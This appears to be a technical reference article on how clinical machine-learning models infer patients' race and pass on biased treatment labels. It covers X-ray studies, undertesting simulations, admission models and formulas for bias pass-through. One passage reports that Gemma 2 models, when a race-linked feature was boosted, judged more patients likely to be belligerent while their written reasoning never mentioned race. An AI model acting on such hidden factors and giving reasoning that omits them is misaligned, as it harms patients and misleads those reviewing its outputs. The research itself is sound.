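Medical images are the most surprising case, since doctors know of no reliable sign of race in an X-ray. Judy Gichoya, Imon Banerjee and colleagues showed in *Reading Race* (2021; journal version 2022) that models could predict self-reported race from the pixels alone, across several kinds of scan and many datasets. Kim, Kim and colleagues confirmed this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), which tested six image models on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital. Four had been trained on everyday images and two on medical ones, and all six could distinguish Black from White patients, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.90. Models predict race less accurately from microscope slides of tissue. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of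 Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), the average AUC was 0.662, or 0.644 when the researchers balanced the groups in training.

| Data | Groups | AUC for race | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted nursing notes, Boston | Black, White | 0.83 | Adam and colleagues |
| Redacted nursing notes, New York | Black, White | 0.78 | Adam and colleagues |
| Four vital signs, matched patients | Black, White | 0.74 | Velichkovska and colleagues |
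| Hospital records over time | Self-reported race | up to 0.81 | Liao and Voldman |
| Diagnosis codes, age and sex | White, Black, Hispanic, Other | 0.83 | *RIDDLE* |
| Chest X-rays | Black, White | 0.71 to 0.90 | Kim and colleagues |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different groups and models. Velichkovska and colleagues also matched patients on diagnosis, which removes many of the clues that the diagnosis-code study relied on.

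### Being able to infer race and using it

These AUCs don't show that a model trained for another purpose would use the racial information. A model trained to recommend painkillers, unlike one trained to predict race, gives weight to a clue about race only if it helps predict who received painkillers.

Researchers have often blurred this distinction in work on images. An image model converts an X-ray into a row of numbers, and a final layer weighs those numbers to produce a diagnosis. To test for race, researchers keep the trained model fixed, replace the final layer with a new one trained to predict race, and measure its AUC. Gichoya and colleagues tested disease-detection models this way, found that the new layer could predict race, and warned that such models might rely on race.

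Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that the test can't establish that a model uses race in diagnosis. The test gave an AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients both with a disease model and with a model trained only on everyday photographs. Even a model with random, untrained weights gave 0.67. The photograph model can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, because it was never trained to diagnose anything. Glocker and colleagues conclude that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be using race.

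Some researchers look instead for a statistical link between how strongly models encode race and how unequally they perform. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes this as a test for shortcut learning. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that models that detect disease in X-rays and in images of eyes and skin all encode demographic attributes, and argues that this leads to fairness gaps. Looking for a link is more informative than measuring encoding alone, but the encoding and the unequal performance could have a common cause, such as a difference between groups in how common the disease is.

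A more direct test is to change the racial information inside a model and measure how its output changes. In each of two Google Gemma 2 models, Ahsan and Wallace found an internal feature that was more active for Black patients. Used alone, the feature separated Black from White patients with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.72, though the summaries of hospital stays that the models read weren't redacted. They then boosted the feature while the models judged from the summaries whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Boosting the corresponding feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor.

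This shows that the feature can affect a judgement, but it is weaker evidence that the models use race when processing ordinary notes without boosting. The feature also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration, so boosting it may have added more than race to the model's representation of the patient.

To remove race, Kim and colleagues took the row of numbers representing each X-ray and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from race. They then retrained the final layer to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing race lowered AUC by an average of only 0.0015, while removing heart failure, which the models encoded less strongly than race, lowered it by 0.018. The gaps in accuracy between racial groups averaged 0.069, so the use of race that this test can detect explains very little of them. However,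 a more flexible classifier could still recover race from the altered numbers with an AUC of 0.91, so the removal was incomplete.

A small loss of accuracy when race is removed is weak evidence that a model's treatment decisions didn't depend on race. For example, doctors might treat 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients. A model given each patient's eligibility but no information about race can predict treatment with an AUC of 0.900. If it is also given every patient's race and reproduces the full 10-point difference in its scores, the AUC is 0.913. (Both figures are this reference's own arithmetic, with half of each group eligible.) Removing the information about race would lower the AUC by only 0.013 but eliminate the entire disparity. Researchers have to compare a model's recommendations for the two groups to find out whether it uses race.

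## Choosing the biased treatment decision

A difference between a model's recommendations for Black and White patients counts as bias only if the two groups needed treatment equally often. Whether researchers can know this depends on where the training decisions came from. They can simulate decisions based on race alone, simulate decisions based on both race and how ill each patient is, or use doctors' real decisions.

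### Bias by recorded race alone

Adam and colleagues used the simplest design, in which they assigned the condition at random and made the bias depend only on recorded race. They therefore knew the correct treatment decision for every patient, but the notes contained no information about who needed treatment.

This design also applies the bias equally to everyone with the condition, whether their case is obvious or borderline. In practice, bias probably affects borderline cases most, because doctors have the most discretion there. An experimenter could make the simulation more realistic by changing some recorded diagnoses from "ill" to "healthy" in one group only. This would imitate the underdiagnosis of vulnerable groups that *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes in medical data.

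### A higher bar for one group

Suppose instead that doctors give painkillers to White patients who rate their pain at 4 or more out of 10, but to Black patients only if they rate it at 6 or more. Treatment now depends on pain as well as race, and the bias affects only patients who rate their pain at 4 or 5. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) simulated a bias of this form, but in the decision to order a diagnostic test.

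Doctors' testing decisions affect the training data because researchers often take diagnoses from test results and count untested patients as healthy. Many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, get their labels this way. If doctors test one group less readily, more of its sick patients are labeled healthy, and a model trained to predict illness learns from those errors.

The simulation has two equally large groups. Each patient has ten covariates, measurements between 0 and 1 that the model receives as inputs. Chang and colleagues round each one up to the next fifth and add the results to get a risk score from 0 to 10. A patient is ill if the score is above 5. Doctors test everyone whose score is above their group's testing threshold, plus a random 5% of the rest, and the tests are always right. At a threshold of 5, doctors find every ill patient. The researchers then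 raise one group's threshold in steps from 5 to 7. At a threshold of 7, ill patients in that group with scores up to 7 have only a 5% chance of being diagnosed.

They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can learn curved boundaries, on the resulting labels for 2,000 patients. They tested it against the true state of health of 20,000 others and compared the AUC within each group. They repeated this 100 times.

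If the two groups have the same distribution of covariates and the same relationship between covariates and illness, undertesting one group creates no gap in predicted risk. The model can't tell the groups apart from its inputs, so it underestimates risk equally in both, including the group that doctors tested properly. A great deal of illness can therefore go undetected even when there is no gap.

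This result depends on hiding the group from the model. In another set of runs, the theory included each patient's group as a model input. When the groups were otherwise identical and one threshold was 7, the AUC was 0.977 for the fully tested group and 0.834 for the other, a gap of 0.143. A gap that large between otherwise identical groups is possible only if the model can distinguish them.

Chang and colleagues next gave one group a higher risk of illness, with covariates averaging 0.55 compared with 0.35 in the other group. By this reference's own calculation, about 91% of the higher-risk group and 28% of the lower-risk group are ill. When everyone was tested, the AUC gap was 0.7 points. Raising the higher-risk group's threshold to 7 widened the gap to 5.0 points, while raising the lower-risk group's threshold to 7 widened it only to 1.0 point.

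The researchers explain that most ill patients are in the higher-risk group, so undertesting that group hides more illness. At a threshold of 7, undertesting the higher-risk group gives 68% of its patients a wrong label, compared with 26% of the lower-risk group when that group is undertested instead. But the number of ill patients can't be the whole explanation, because undertesting hides about 94% of the ill patients in the lower-risk group and only about 75% in the higher-risk group (percentages calculated for this report).

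The other part of the explanation, which comes from the paper's proof, is whether the labels still rank patients correctly by risk. The table shows the approximate share of patients at a given score who are labeled "ill" when one group's threshold is 7. These shares are our own calculations from the published settings.

| Risk score | Truly ill | Labelled ill if doctors undertest the higher-risk group | Labelled ill if doctors undertest the lower-risk group |
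|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5.2 | 100% | 64% | 41% |
| 6.6 | 100% | 12% | 93% |
| 7.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most patients with a score of 5.2 belong to the lower-risk group, and nearly all those with a score of 6.6 belong to the higher-risk group. If doctors undertest the higher-risk group, the model learns from the labels that patients at 6.6 are less likely to be ill than patients at 5.2, when they are actually more likely to be. If doctors undertest the lower-risk group, the share labelled ill still rises with the score, so the model ranks patients almost as well as before.

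The 5-point gap favors the undertested group, though. That group's AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.900, while the fully tested group's fell from 0.983 to 0.850. Chang and colleagues report the size of the gap but not its direction. AUC within a group also measures only how well the model ranks that group's patients, so a model could score the whole group too low and still have a perfect AUC. The paper doesn't report how many ill patients in each group fall below the threshold for action, which a hospital would need to know. A second measure comes closer to this by comparing ill patients in one group with healthy patients in the other. The gap on that measure grew from 3.9 to 16.6 points when the higher-risk group was undertested, and to 5.7 points when the lower-risk group was.

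Gaps can also arise when the same measurements indicate different risks in the two groups, as when heart attacks cause different symptoms in women and men. In the simulation, these gaps widened as one group's pattern of illness moved further from the pattern doctors used to decide whom to test.

### Checking the bias against real patients

Chang and colleagues looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III from the same Boston hospital. They compared the rates of nine common tests across 417,923 admissions. Black patients were significantly less likely to get each of seven tests. For example, 73.7% of White patients' admissions and 68.2% of Black patients' included a complete blood count. Rates of the other two, troponin T and D-dimer, did not differ significantly.

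These are raw rates, and doctors ought to test older and sicker patients more. Chang and colleagues accept that the figures don't prove undertesting. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared Black and White emergency patients of the same age and sex, with the same complaint and triage score, which records how urgently they need care. In Boston, this matching shrank the gap in the rate of blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. Matched Black patients were tested more often for troponin, a marker of heart damage, at 19.3% against 17.2%. The pattern was similar at a hospital in Michigan.

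Basing the size of the bias on the raw blood-count gap would therefore have made it about five times too large (this reference's own arithmetic). The matched figures rely on triage scores, which may also be biased, although leaving the scores out gave similar results. The matched visits covered only about half of the Boston visits by Black patients and a fifth of those by White patients. The study also can't show whether doctors tested Black patients too little or White patients too much.

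Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, applied the design to real records. They selected 5,301 Black and White patients from MIMIC-III and trained models to predict sepsis from 13 features. About 90% of the patients had had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true. They then simulated testing policies based on qSOFA, a bedside score for spotting likely sepsis, and made one race up to twice as likely as the other to be tested. In the training data, they labeled every untested patient as healthy.

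This design is the best template for future work on treatment decisions because it combines real symptoms, real illness and a known bias. The bias could severely harm a model's performance. In one setting, the median AUC was 0.633 for a model trained on the true labels and 0.342 for a model trained only on the biased labels of one racial group. The second value is well below chance, so that model tended to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

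### Decisions that doctors really made

Recorded decisions contain bias in its real form and size, but the record doesn't separate it from medical judgement. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used records of 376,211 emergency visits to the Boston hospital and trained pairs of neural networks to predict whether a visit would end in admission. Both networks in a pair received information such as the patient's age, sex, vital signs, triage score and complaint, but only one received race. They started both networks from the same weights, trained them on the same batches of data and repeated the process 50 times, so that they wouldn't mistake chance differences for an effect of race.

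Including race lowered the predicted probability of admission by an average of 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for White patients. With equal numbers from each group, the changes were −1.5, −3.0 and +3.2 points. The paper's abstract pairs these figures with effect sizes from the first analysis. When the researchers shuffled the race labels, the changes for these three groups nearly disappeared. Including race barely changed overall performance, with an AUC of 0.838 without it and 0.839 with it.

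In the paper's validation data, staff admitted 43.5% of White patients and 28.4% of Black patients, a gap of 15.1 points. The model trained with race predicted admission for 38.6% and 17.4%, a gap of 21.2 points. The model trained without race predicted it for 37.8% and 23.4%, a gap of 14.4 points. Leaving out race narrowed the gap in predicted admissions by about a third, but it was still nearly as wide as the gap in the records. The paper doesn't make this comparison; the gaps were calculated for this reference from the paper's published results.

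These data don't show how much of the remaining 14.4 points is bias, but the matched comparison by Chang and colleagues suggests that much of it isn't. At the same hospital, matching reduced the gap in admissions from 15.0 points to 2.7, so age, sex, complaint and urgency probably explain most of that gap.

Licoppe and colleagues warn that a model with race as an input could underestimate Black patients' need for admission, because it identified only 43.2% of their admissions, compared with 53.5% for the model without race. But these percentages measure agreement with what staff did. If staff admitted a patient needlessly, a model's prediction that the patient could go home is scored as an error. The percentages also exclude every patient whom staff wrongly sent home, and those patients are the most likely to have suffered from bias.

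A better label can resolve such doubts. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used a US health survey of 18,000 people that recorded both whether a doctor had ever diagnosed diabetes and the result of a blood test offered to all participants. They trained a model to predict the doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, then checked its predictions against a label that also counted the blood test. The model underestimated diabetes in every group, but most among Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The researchers think unequal access to doctors is part of the reason, since people who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The model could have looked accurate for every group if they had checked it only against doctors' diagnoses.

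With the better label, a blood test, including race made predictions more accurate. A model without race gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a diabetes risk of 1.15%, below the 1.5% at which screening becomes worthwhile. The true rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. In the admission study, by contrast, including race lowered Black patients' scores towards the rate at which staff had admitted them. The case for deleting race is much stronger when the label is a decision, such as admission, than when it is a measurement of disease.

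### When the test labels are suspect too

Hospital records rarely contain a test that everyone had, which makes it hard to measure a model's bias. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) explain this problem in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, a response to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who found that X-ray models wrongly reported "no finding" more often for historically underserved groups and concluded that the models underdiagnosed them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took their labels from past radiology reports and split the data at random into training and test sets. If radiologists had underdiagnosed a group, the same mistakes would appear in both sets.

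Suppose that 100 White and 100 Black patients all have pneumonia, and that radiologists recorded it for every White patient but missed it in 20 of the Black patients. A model that copies the radiologists agrees with all 200 labels, so it looks fair. A model that finds every case disagrees with 20 labels, all of them for Black patients, so it looks biased. (The numbers are this reference's own.)

The training and test labels come from the same source, so if researchers assume that the test labels are correct, they must assume the same of the training labels, and then the model had no underdiagnosis to learn. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can't separate a model's bias from the dataset's without outside knowledge of how the labels went wrong. They don't suggest that the X-ray models were fair. Differences between groups in age or in how common a disease is can also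 produce unequal error rates, and developers can correct for those, for example by giving some patients more weight in training. For systematically wrong labels, the most effective remedy is to have experts label the images again.

The logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how far flawed labels mislead in practice. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) gives one measurement, for models that outline anatomy in medical scans. It reports that the models' disadvantage for younger patients looked 40% larger on flawed labels than on the best available ones (0.056 against 0.040), so in this case the flawed labels exaggerated a real bias.

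Statistical corrections for missing or distorted labels need assumptions about why clinicians acted as they did. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where clinicians' expectations affect which outcomes are observed. It argues that such assumptions are hard to justify there, partly because clinicians may respond to things at the bedside that nobody records. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest simulation experiments as one way forward, since an experimenter who creates the bias knows exactly which labels are wrong.

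### What the doctors were reacting to

An experimenter who invents a bias must also decide what triggers it. If the trigger is recorded race, a model trained on redacted notes can copy the bias only as far as the notes still reveal race. If the trigger is something else that remains in the notes, the model can copy the bias directly.

Hostile descriptions of patients are a plausible trigger for the biased decision. The review *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that Black patients' odds of having a negative description anywhere in their notes were 2.54 times those of other patients. The finding doesn't establish that doctors make different treatment decisions for patients described this way, but a simulation can assume they do. Suppose that the notes of 20% of Black patients and 10% of White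 patients call them "aggressive", and that doctors give the treatment to 40% of patients with that word in their notes and 80% of all others. Then 72% of Black patients and 76% of White patients receive the treatment.

A model that learns this rule reproduces the whole 4-point gap in its average scores, so the pass-through is 100%. Yet the word barely predicts race, with an AUC of 0.55 (this reference's own calculation). Deleting every mention of race would not change the gap, and a test of how well the notes predict race would show little sign of a problem.

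Models can pick up clinicians' reactions from a record. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a commercial sepsis model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The university suggests that the model may have been relying on doctors' suspicions, revealed by their orders for tests and treatment.

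A racial disparity can also arise from differences between hospitals, as Lee and colleagues suggested might happen with pain treatment. Suppose that one hospital treats 80% of its patients and another treats 60%, regardless of race. If three quarters of White patients go to the first and three quarters of Black patients go to the second, 75% of White patients and 65% of Black patients get treatment (this reference's own arithmetic). Neither hospital's data contain a racial gap, so a model trained on data from only one of them couldn't learn it. A model trained on both could learn the gap by recognising each hospital's style of note-taking. All the patients in MIMIC-III come from one hospital, so an experimenter using it would have to invent a second to study this.

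### Percentages and percentage points

The experimenter also has to set the size of the bias, and published disparities are easy to misread. If doctors treat 80% of White patients and Black patients are "30% less likely" to be treated, the gap is 24 percentage points. A gap of 30 points would put the rate for Black patients at 50%, making them 37.5% less likely to be treated. If doctors treated only 20% of White patients, a disparity of "30% less likely" would be a gap of 6 points.

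Mistaking a relative difference for percentage points can change which result a reader takes from a simulation. Adam and colleagues cite the figure of 30% and also report a run with an injected bias of 30 points. At a base rate of 80%, a relative difference of 30% is 24 points, so that run has a quarter more bias than the cited figure implies (this reference's own arithmetic).

Researchers themselves sometimes confuse percentages with percentage points. Licoppe and colleagues report a "10.3% reduction" in the share of Black patients' admissions that their model identified, but the drop from 0.535 to 0.432 is 10.3 percentage points, or about 19% of the original figure.

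Which disparity looks larger can depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or in relative terms. In the matched Boston visits, the gap was 1.7 points for blood counts (63.0% against 61.3%) and 0.9 points for blood cultures (10.3% against 9.5%; the gap was calculated before rounding). In relative terms, Black patients were about 3% less likely to get a blood count and about 8% less likely to get a culture. Relative differences also depend on whether treated or untreated patients are counted. A fall in treatment from 80% to 70% makes a patient 12.5% less likely to be treated but 50% more likely to go without (this reference's own arithmetic). Reporting both groups' treatment rates avoids the ambiguity.

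## How much of the bias the model passes on, and how to measure it

In the simplest design, treatment depends only on eligibility and race, so researchers can calculate the racial gap that a perfectly fitted model would show and compare it with the published result. The calculation also shows that the same model's scores can produce no gap, a small gap or a very large one, depending on how researchers turn them into recommendations.

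### The gap from a perfectly fitted model

Suppose doctors treat eligible White patients at rate *p* and eligible Black patients at rate *p* − *b*, so that *b* is the injected bias. Let *x* be a redacted record and *q*(*x*) the probability that such a record belongs to a Black patient. Among eligible patients with record *x*, a share 1 − *q*(*x*) are White and get treatment at rate *p*. The other *q*(*x*) are Black and get it at rate *p* − *b*. The treatment rate for the whole set is therefore

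*p* × (1 − *q*(*x*)) + (*p* − *b*) × *q*(*x*) = *p* − *b* × *q*(*x*).

This is the general form of the score worked out earlier for rates of 80% and 70%. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) use the same step in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* to work out what a model learns from biased disease labels. Similarly, *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that an insurance price calculated without a sensitive attribute still depends on how probable that attribute is, given everything else about the customer.

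Averaging the score within each group and subtracting gives

gap in mean scores = *b* × (mean *q* among Black patients − mean *q* among White patients).

Dividing by *b* leaves the difference in brackets, which is the pass-through measured in mean scores (this reference's own derivation). The base rate *p* no longer appears in the expression. If the records contain no trace of race, *q* is the same for everyone, so the pass-through is 0. If they reveal race completely, *q* is 1 for every Black patient and 0 for every White patient, so the pass-through is 1.

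Statisticians call the quantity in brackets Tjur's coefficient of discrimination. *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* gives an example that uses age to predict death in hospital. The average predicted risk was 33.1% among patients who died and 11.5% among survivors, so the coefficient was 0.22. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures* proves that the coefficient equals a measure of explained variation if the average prediction matches the actual share of events. So a pass-through of 0.33 roughly means that the records explain a third of the variation in race.

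Studies usually report an AUC for race instead of this coefficient, and converting one to the other requires an assumption about how the evidence of race is distributed. The table assumes that there are equal numbers of Black and White patients, and that the log-odds of being Black are normally distributed within each group, with the same variance. All of the table's figures are this report's own calculations.

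| AUC for race | Pass-through | Gap in mean scores from a 10-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.2 points |
| 0.78 | 0.24 | 2.4 points |
| 0.83 | 0.33 | 3.3 points |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 4.9 points |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 6.5 points |
| 1.00 | 1 | 10 points |

At an AUC of 0.83, the average *q* is about two thirds among Black patients and one third among White patients. If doctors treat 80% of White patients and 70% of Black patients, the mean score is 80 − 10 × ⅓ = 76.7% for White patients and 80 − 10 × ⅔ = 73.3% for Black patients, which leaves about a third of the original 10-point gap.

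The pass-through also depends on the balance of the groups. About 10% of the patients in the full Boston cohort were Black. With that mix and the same AUC of 0.83, the pass-through falls from 0.33 to about 0.20, because a record has to contain much stronger evidence before a patient is more likely to be Black than White. The mean scores would be about 79.2% for White patients and 77.2% for Black patients (this reference's own arithmetic). Adam and colleagues balanced the groups, which probably made the effect easier to see than it would be in a model trained on all the hospital's patients.

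### Comparison with the published 3 points

Adam and colleagues' best model for predicting race had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston. With that AUC, the formula gives gaps of 3.3 and 9.8 points for injected biases of 10 and 30 points. They reported gaps of about 3 and nearly 10 points.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that imperfect guesses about race explain the shrinkage. The AUC of 0.83 comes from an ensemble trained on the recorded race of some 19,600 patients, including newborns. The treatment model was a logistic regression trained on about 3,200 adults, without data on their race. Logistic regression alone reached an AUC of only 0.78 at predicting race. With that value, the formula gives gaps of 2.4 and 7.1 points, somewhat smaller than the published ones.

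A real model can also pass on more bias than the formula predicts. The formula assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that 70% of patients with a *q* of 70% are Black. A model with 17 times as many words as patients is likely to be overconfident, which pushes the two groups' scores further apart. In the extreme case, the model would replace each probability with a guess of "Black" or "White". At an AUC of 0.83, those guesses would be right for 75% of each group, and the pass-through would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 (this reference's own arithmetic). In the 2022 experiment, the small training set may have lowered the gap while overconfidence raised it, so the close match with the formula could be partly luck.

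A model trained on treatment decisions can, on average, learn race about as well as a model trained on race itself, even though each decision is only weak evidence of race. Ridge regression, a linear relative of the model that Adam and colleagues used, illustrates why. Its predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. If an experimenter trains it on eligible patients and averages its scores over many random draws of the decisions, the average score for a new patient is exactly *p* − *b* × *r*, where *r* is what the same regression would predict if its labels were race (this reference's own derivation). Randomness in the decisions makes single runs erratic but leaves the average gap unchanged. For logistic regression, the formula holds only approximately.

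The formula also helps determine whether the published gap covers eligible patients or all patients. If it covers all patients, the pass-through is about 60%, and a calibrated model would need an AUC for race of about 0.94 to produce that, well above anything Adam and colleagues achieved. If it covers eligible patients, the pass-through is 30%, which fits the AUCs they achieved much better.

### What a threshold does to the same scores

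With treatment rates of 80% and 70%, every ideal score lies between 0.70 and 0.80, so the gap in yes-or-no recommendations depends almost entirely on the threshold. The table uses the same scores throughout, calculated for this reference at an AUC of 0.83.

| Threshold | White patients recommended | Black patients recommended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.72 | 96% | 64% | 32 points |
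| 0.75 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 0.78 | 36% | 4% | 32 points |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model recommends treatment for exactly those patients whose records look more White than Black. The gap in recommended treatment between White and Black patients is 50 percentage points, five times the injected bias. It would be just as large if doctors had treated 76% of White patients and 74% of Black patients, because a threshold halfway between the two rates sorts patients by apparent race however close the rates are.

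The gap in mean scores is the average of the gaps at all thresholds from 0 to 1. Here the gap is zero over nine tenths of that range and averages about 33 points over the remaining tenth, which gives the 3.3 points. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes two other measures that don't depend on a single threshold. The first is the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves. It equals the gap in mean scores here, 0.033, because Black patients' scores are lower throughout the distribution. The second is the area between the density curves, which is 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 2 however small the injected bias is (this reference's own calculations). The first is therefore the better guide to how much bias the model passes on, and the second to how large the gap could be at the worst threshold.

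*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) analyses the same problem in classifiers that predict people's demographic group. Choosing the most probable class for each person distorts the totals most when the data contain no information about the group, because everyone is then assigned to the largest class. A perfect classifier adds no distortion, and for classifiers in between, the average error limits the distortion. The treatment model at a threshold of 0.50 is close to the worst case, because it recommends treatment for all eligible patients, while doctors treated 75% of them.

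Real scores vary more than these ideal ones, so the choice of threshold matters less. Suppose doctors' decisions also depend on need, which the records show, and White patients' treatment rates are spread evenly from 40% to 100%. Black patients' rates are 10 points lower at the same level of need. Only a few patients then have scores close enough to the threshold for a small shift to change their recommendation. The gap is about 5.5 points at every threshold from 0.40 to 0.90, instead of jumping between 0 and 50 (this reference's own arithmetic). Limited data have a similar effect, because chance associations between words and treatment scatter the scores even when need doesn't vary.

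Without any scatter, a threshold of 0.50 would have made the gap jump suddenly in the 2022 experiment. If White patients' treatment rate stayed at 80%, injected biases of 10, 20 and 30 points would give no gap, and biases of 40 and 50 points would give gaps of about 38 and 48 points (this reference's own arithmetic). The published gap instead grew roughly in proportion to the bias.

Yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate a bias, a common problem called bias amplification. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) tested this with ordinary photographs and pictures of clothing. The researchers sorted the pictures into two arbitrary classes and created two groups by inverting some of the images, more often in one class than in the other. When group and class were partly linked, the models' predictions consistently differed between groups by more than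 the labels did. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class, and very small training sets produced less of it. It was lowest with a moderate penalty on large weights and increased when the penalty was weaker or stronger. The 2022 paper on race-redacted data doesn't report its penalty strength, and the penalty could have widened or narrowed any gap between groups in its yes-or-no predictions.

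A hospital can reintroduce the bias when it picks its threshold from past data. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to identify dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms. They grouped the images by scanner maker, which a model could recognise perfectly. For one maker at a time, they relabelled the images of 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as "not dense". They then set the threshold so that 10% of the non-dense validation images would be false alarms.

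When the mislabelled group was the largest, with 89% of the images, the model trained on biased labels still found 89.8% of that group's dense images when the validation labels were correct. The same model found only 51.8% when the validation labels shared the training labels' bias. Many of its correct detections were then counted as false alarms, so keeping false alarms at 10% required a much higher threshold.

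### Stronger proxies, larger gaps

The formula implies that the gap should be larger when the data reveal the group more accurately. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested this on seven datasets, two of them medical. The researchers changed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the favourable labels in the disadvantaged group's training and validation records to unfavourable ones. They left the test labels unchanged, trained ordinary models with no fairness correction and without the group as an input, and repeated each experiment ten times.

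The main measure was the gap in true-positive rates, meaning the share of people with a favourable true label whom the model identifies. The table gives this gap in percentage points and lists the datasets by how well a separate model could guess the group.

| Prediction and groups | AUC for group | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in chest X-rays, by sex | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
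| High income, by marital status | 0.989 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Low local crime rate, by race | 0.985 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| High income, by sex | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin disease, by skin type | 0.895 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| Good credit, by age | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| No reoffending (Compas), by race | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

At one end of the table, sex is almost perfectly recognisable in chest X-rays, and the gap rose from 1 point to 48. At the other is Compas, a dataset about reoffending among US defendants. Race is hard to predict from the other details in Compas, and even changing every favourable label for Black defendants did not significantly change the gap. The redacted nursing notes, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78, fall in the middle, near the skin and credit datasets.

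The datasets differ in much more than their proxies, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. In the employment data, for example, the disadvantaged group made up only 11% of the records, which limits how much its labels can affect a model. A further experiment on the sex-and-income and employment data gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed the feature most strongly correlated with the group, retrained, and repeated this until a model could no longer predict the group. In both datasets, changing more labels widened the gap less as the remaining proxies got weaker.

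In Compas, the biased labels harmed both groups, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Trained on the original labels, the logistic regression correctly identified 85% of the White defendants and 68% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. When all of Black defendants' favourable labels were changed, those rates fell to 22% and 7%. The model could not tell the groups apart well, so the changed labels affected its predictions for both. A support vector classifier ended up identifying none of these defendants in either group, so its gap was zero. In the chest X-rays, by contrast, the rate for men rose slightly, from 46% to 52%, while the rate for women fell from 44% to 3%.

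Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in images of skin, eyes and chests. They relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered labels, and tested them on the original ones. Across eleven combinations of dataset and group, the AUC for identifying the group from the images ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. Where it was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group but mostly not for the other. Models trained on the altered labels also encoded the group more strongly when the images made it easier to identify. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant pattern of this kind.

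Despite this result, race-redacted notes could still cause trouble at an AUC of 0.83, because Jones and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a diagnosis. If a quarter of a group's ill patients are mislabelled, 75% still have the right label, so a clear case of disease should score at least 0.75, well above the threshold, even if the model recognises the group perfectly. Only less clear cases can cross the threshold. The formula predicts a gap in mean scores at any AUC above 0.5, and accuracy at a single threshold can easily miss it.

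### Which patients to count

Researchers can measure the gap in treatment recommendations between racial groups across all patients, which tests for demographic parity, or only among patients who need treatment, which gives the true-positive gap.

The true-positive gap and the gap over all patients can differ greatly for the same model. In the chest X-rays with all labels changed, the first was 48 points and the second was 10, because most patients don't have any given disease and counting them dilutes the difference. That model missed 97% of the disease findings in women, but a hospital that looked only at overall rates would see a modest gap.

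In Compas, the gap in overall rates fell from 26 points when the researchers changed no labels to 12 when they changed all of Black defendants' favourable ones. With the support vector classifier, it fell to zero. This measure therefore made the models trained on the most biased data look the fairest. The true-positive gap was little better, since it barely changed. The failure is obvious from each group's separate rates, so a study should report those as well as the difference between them.

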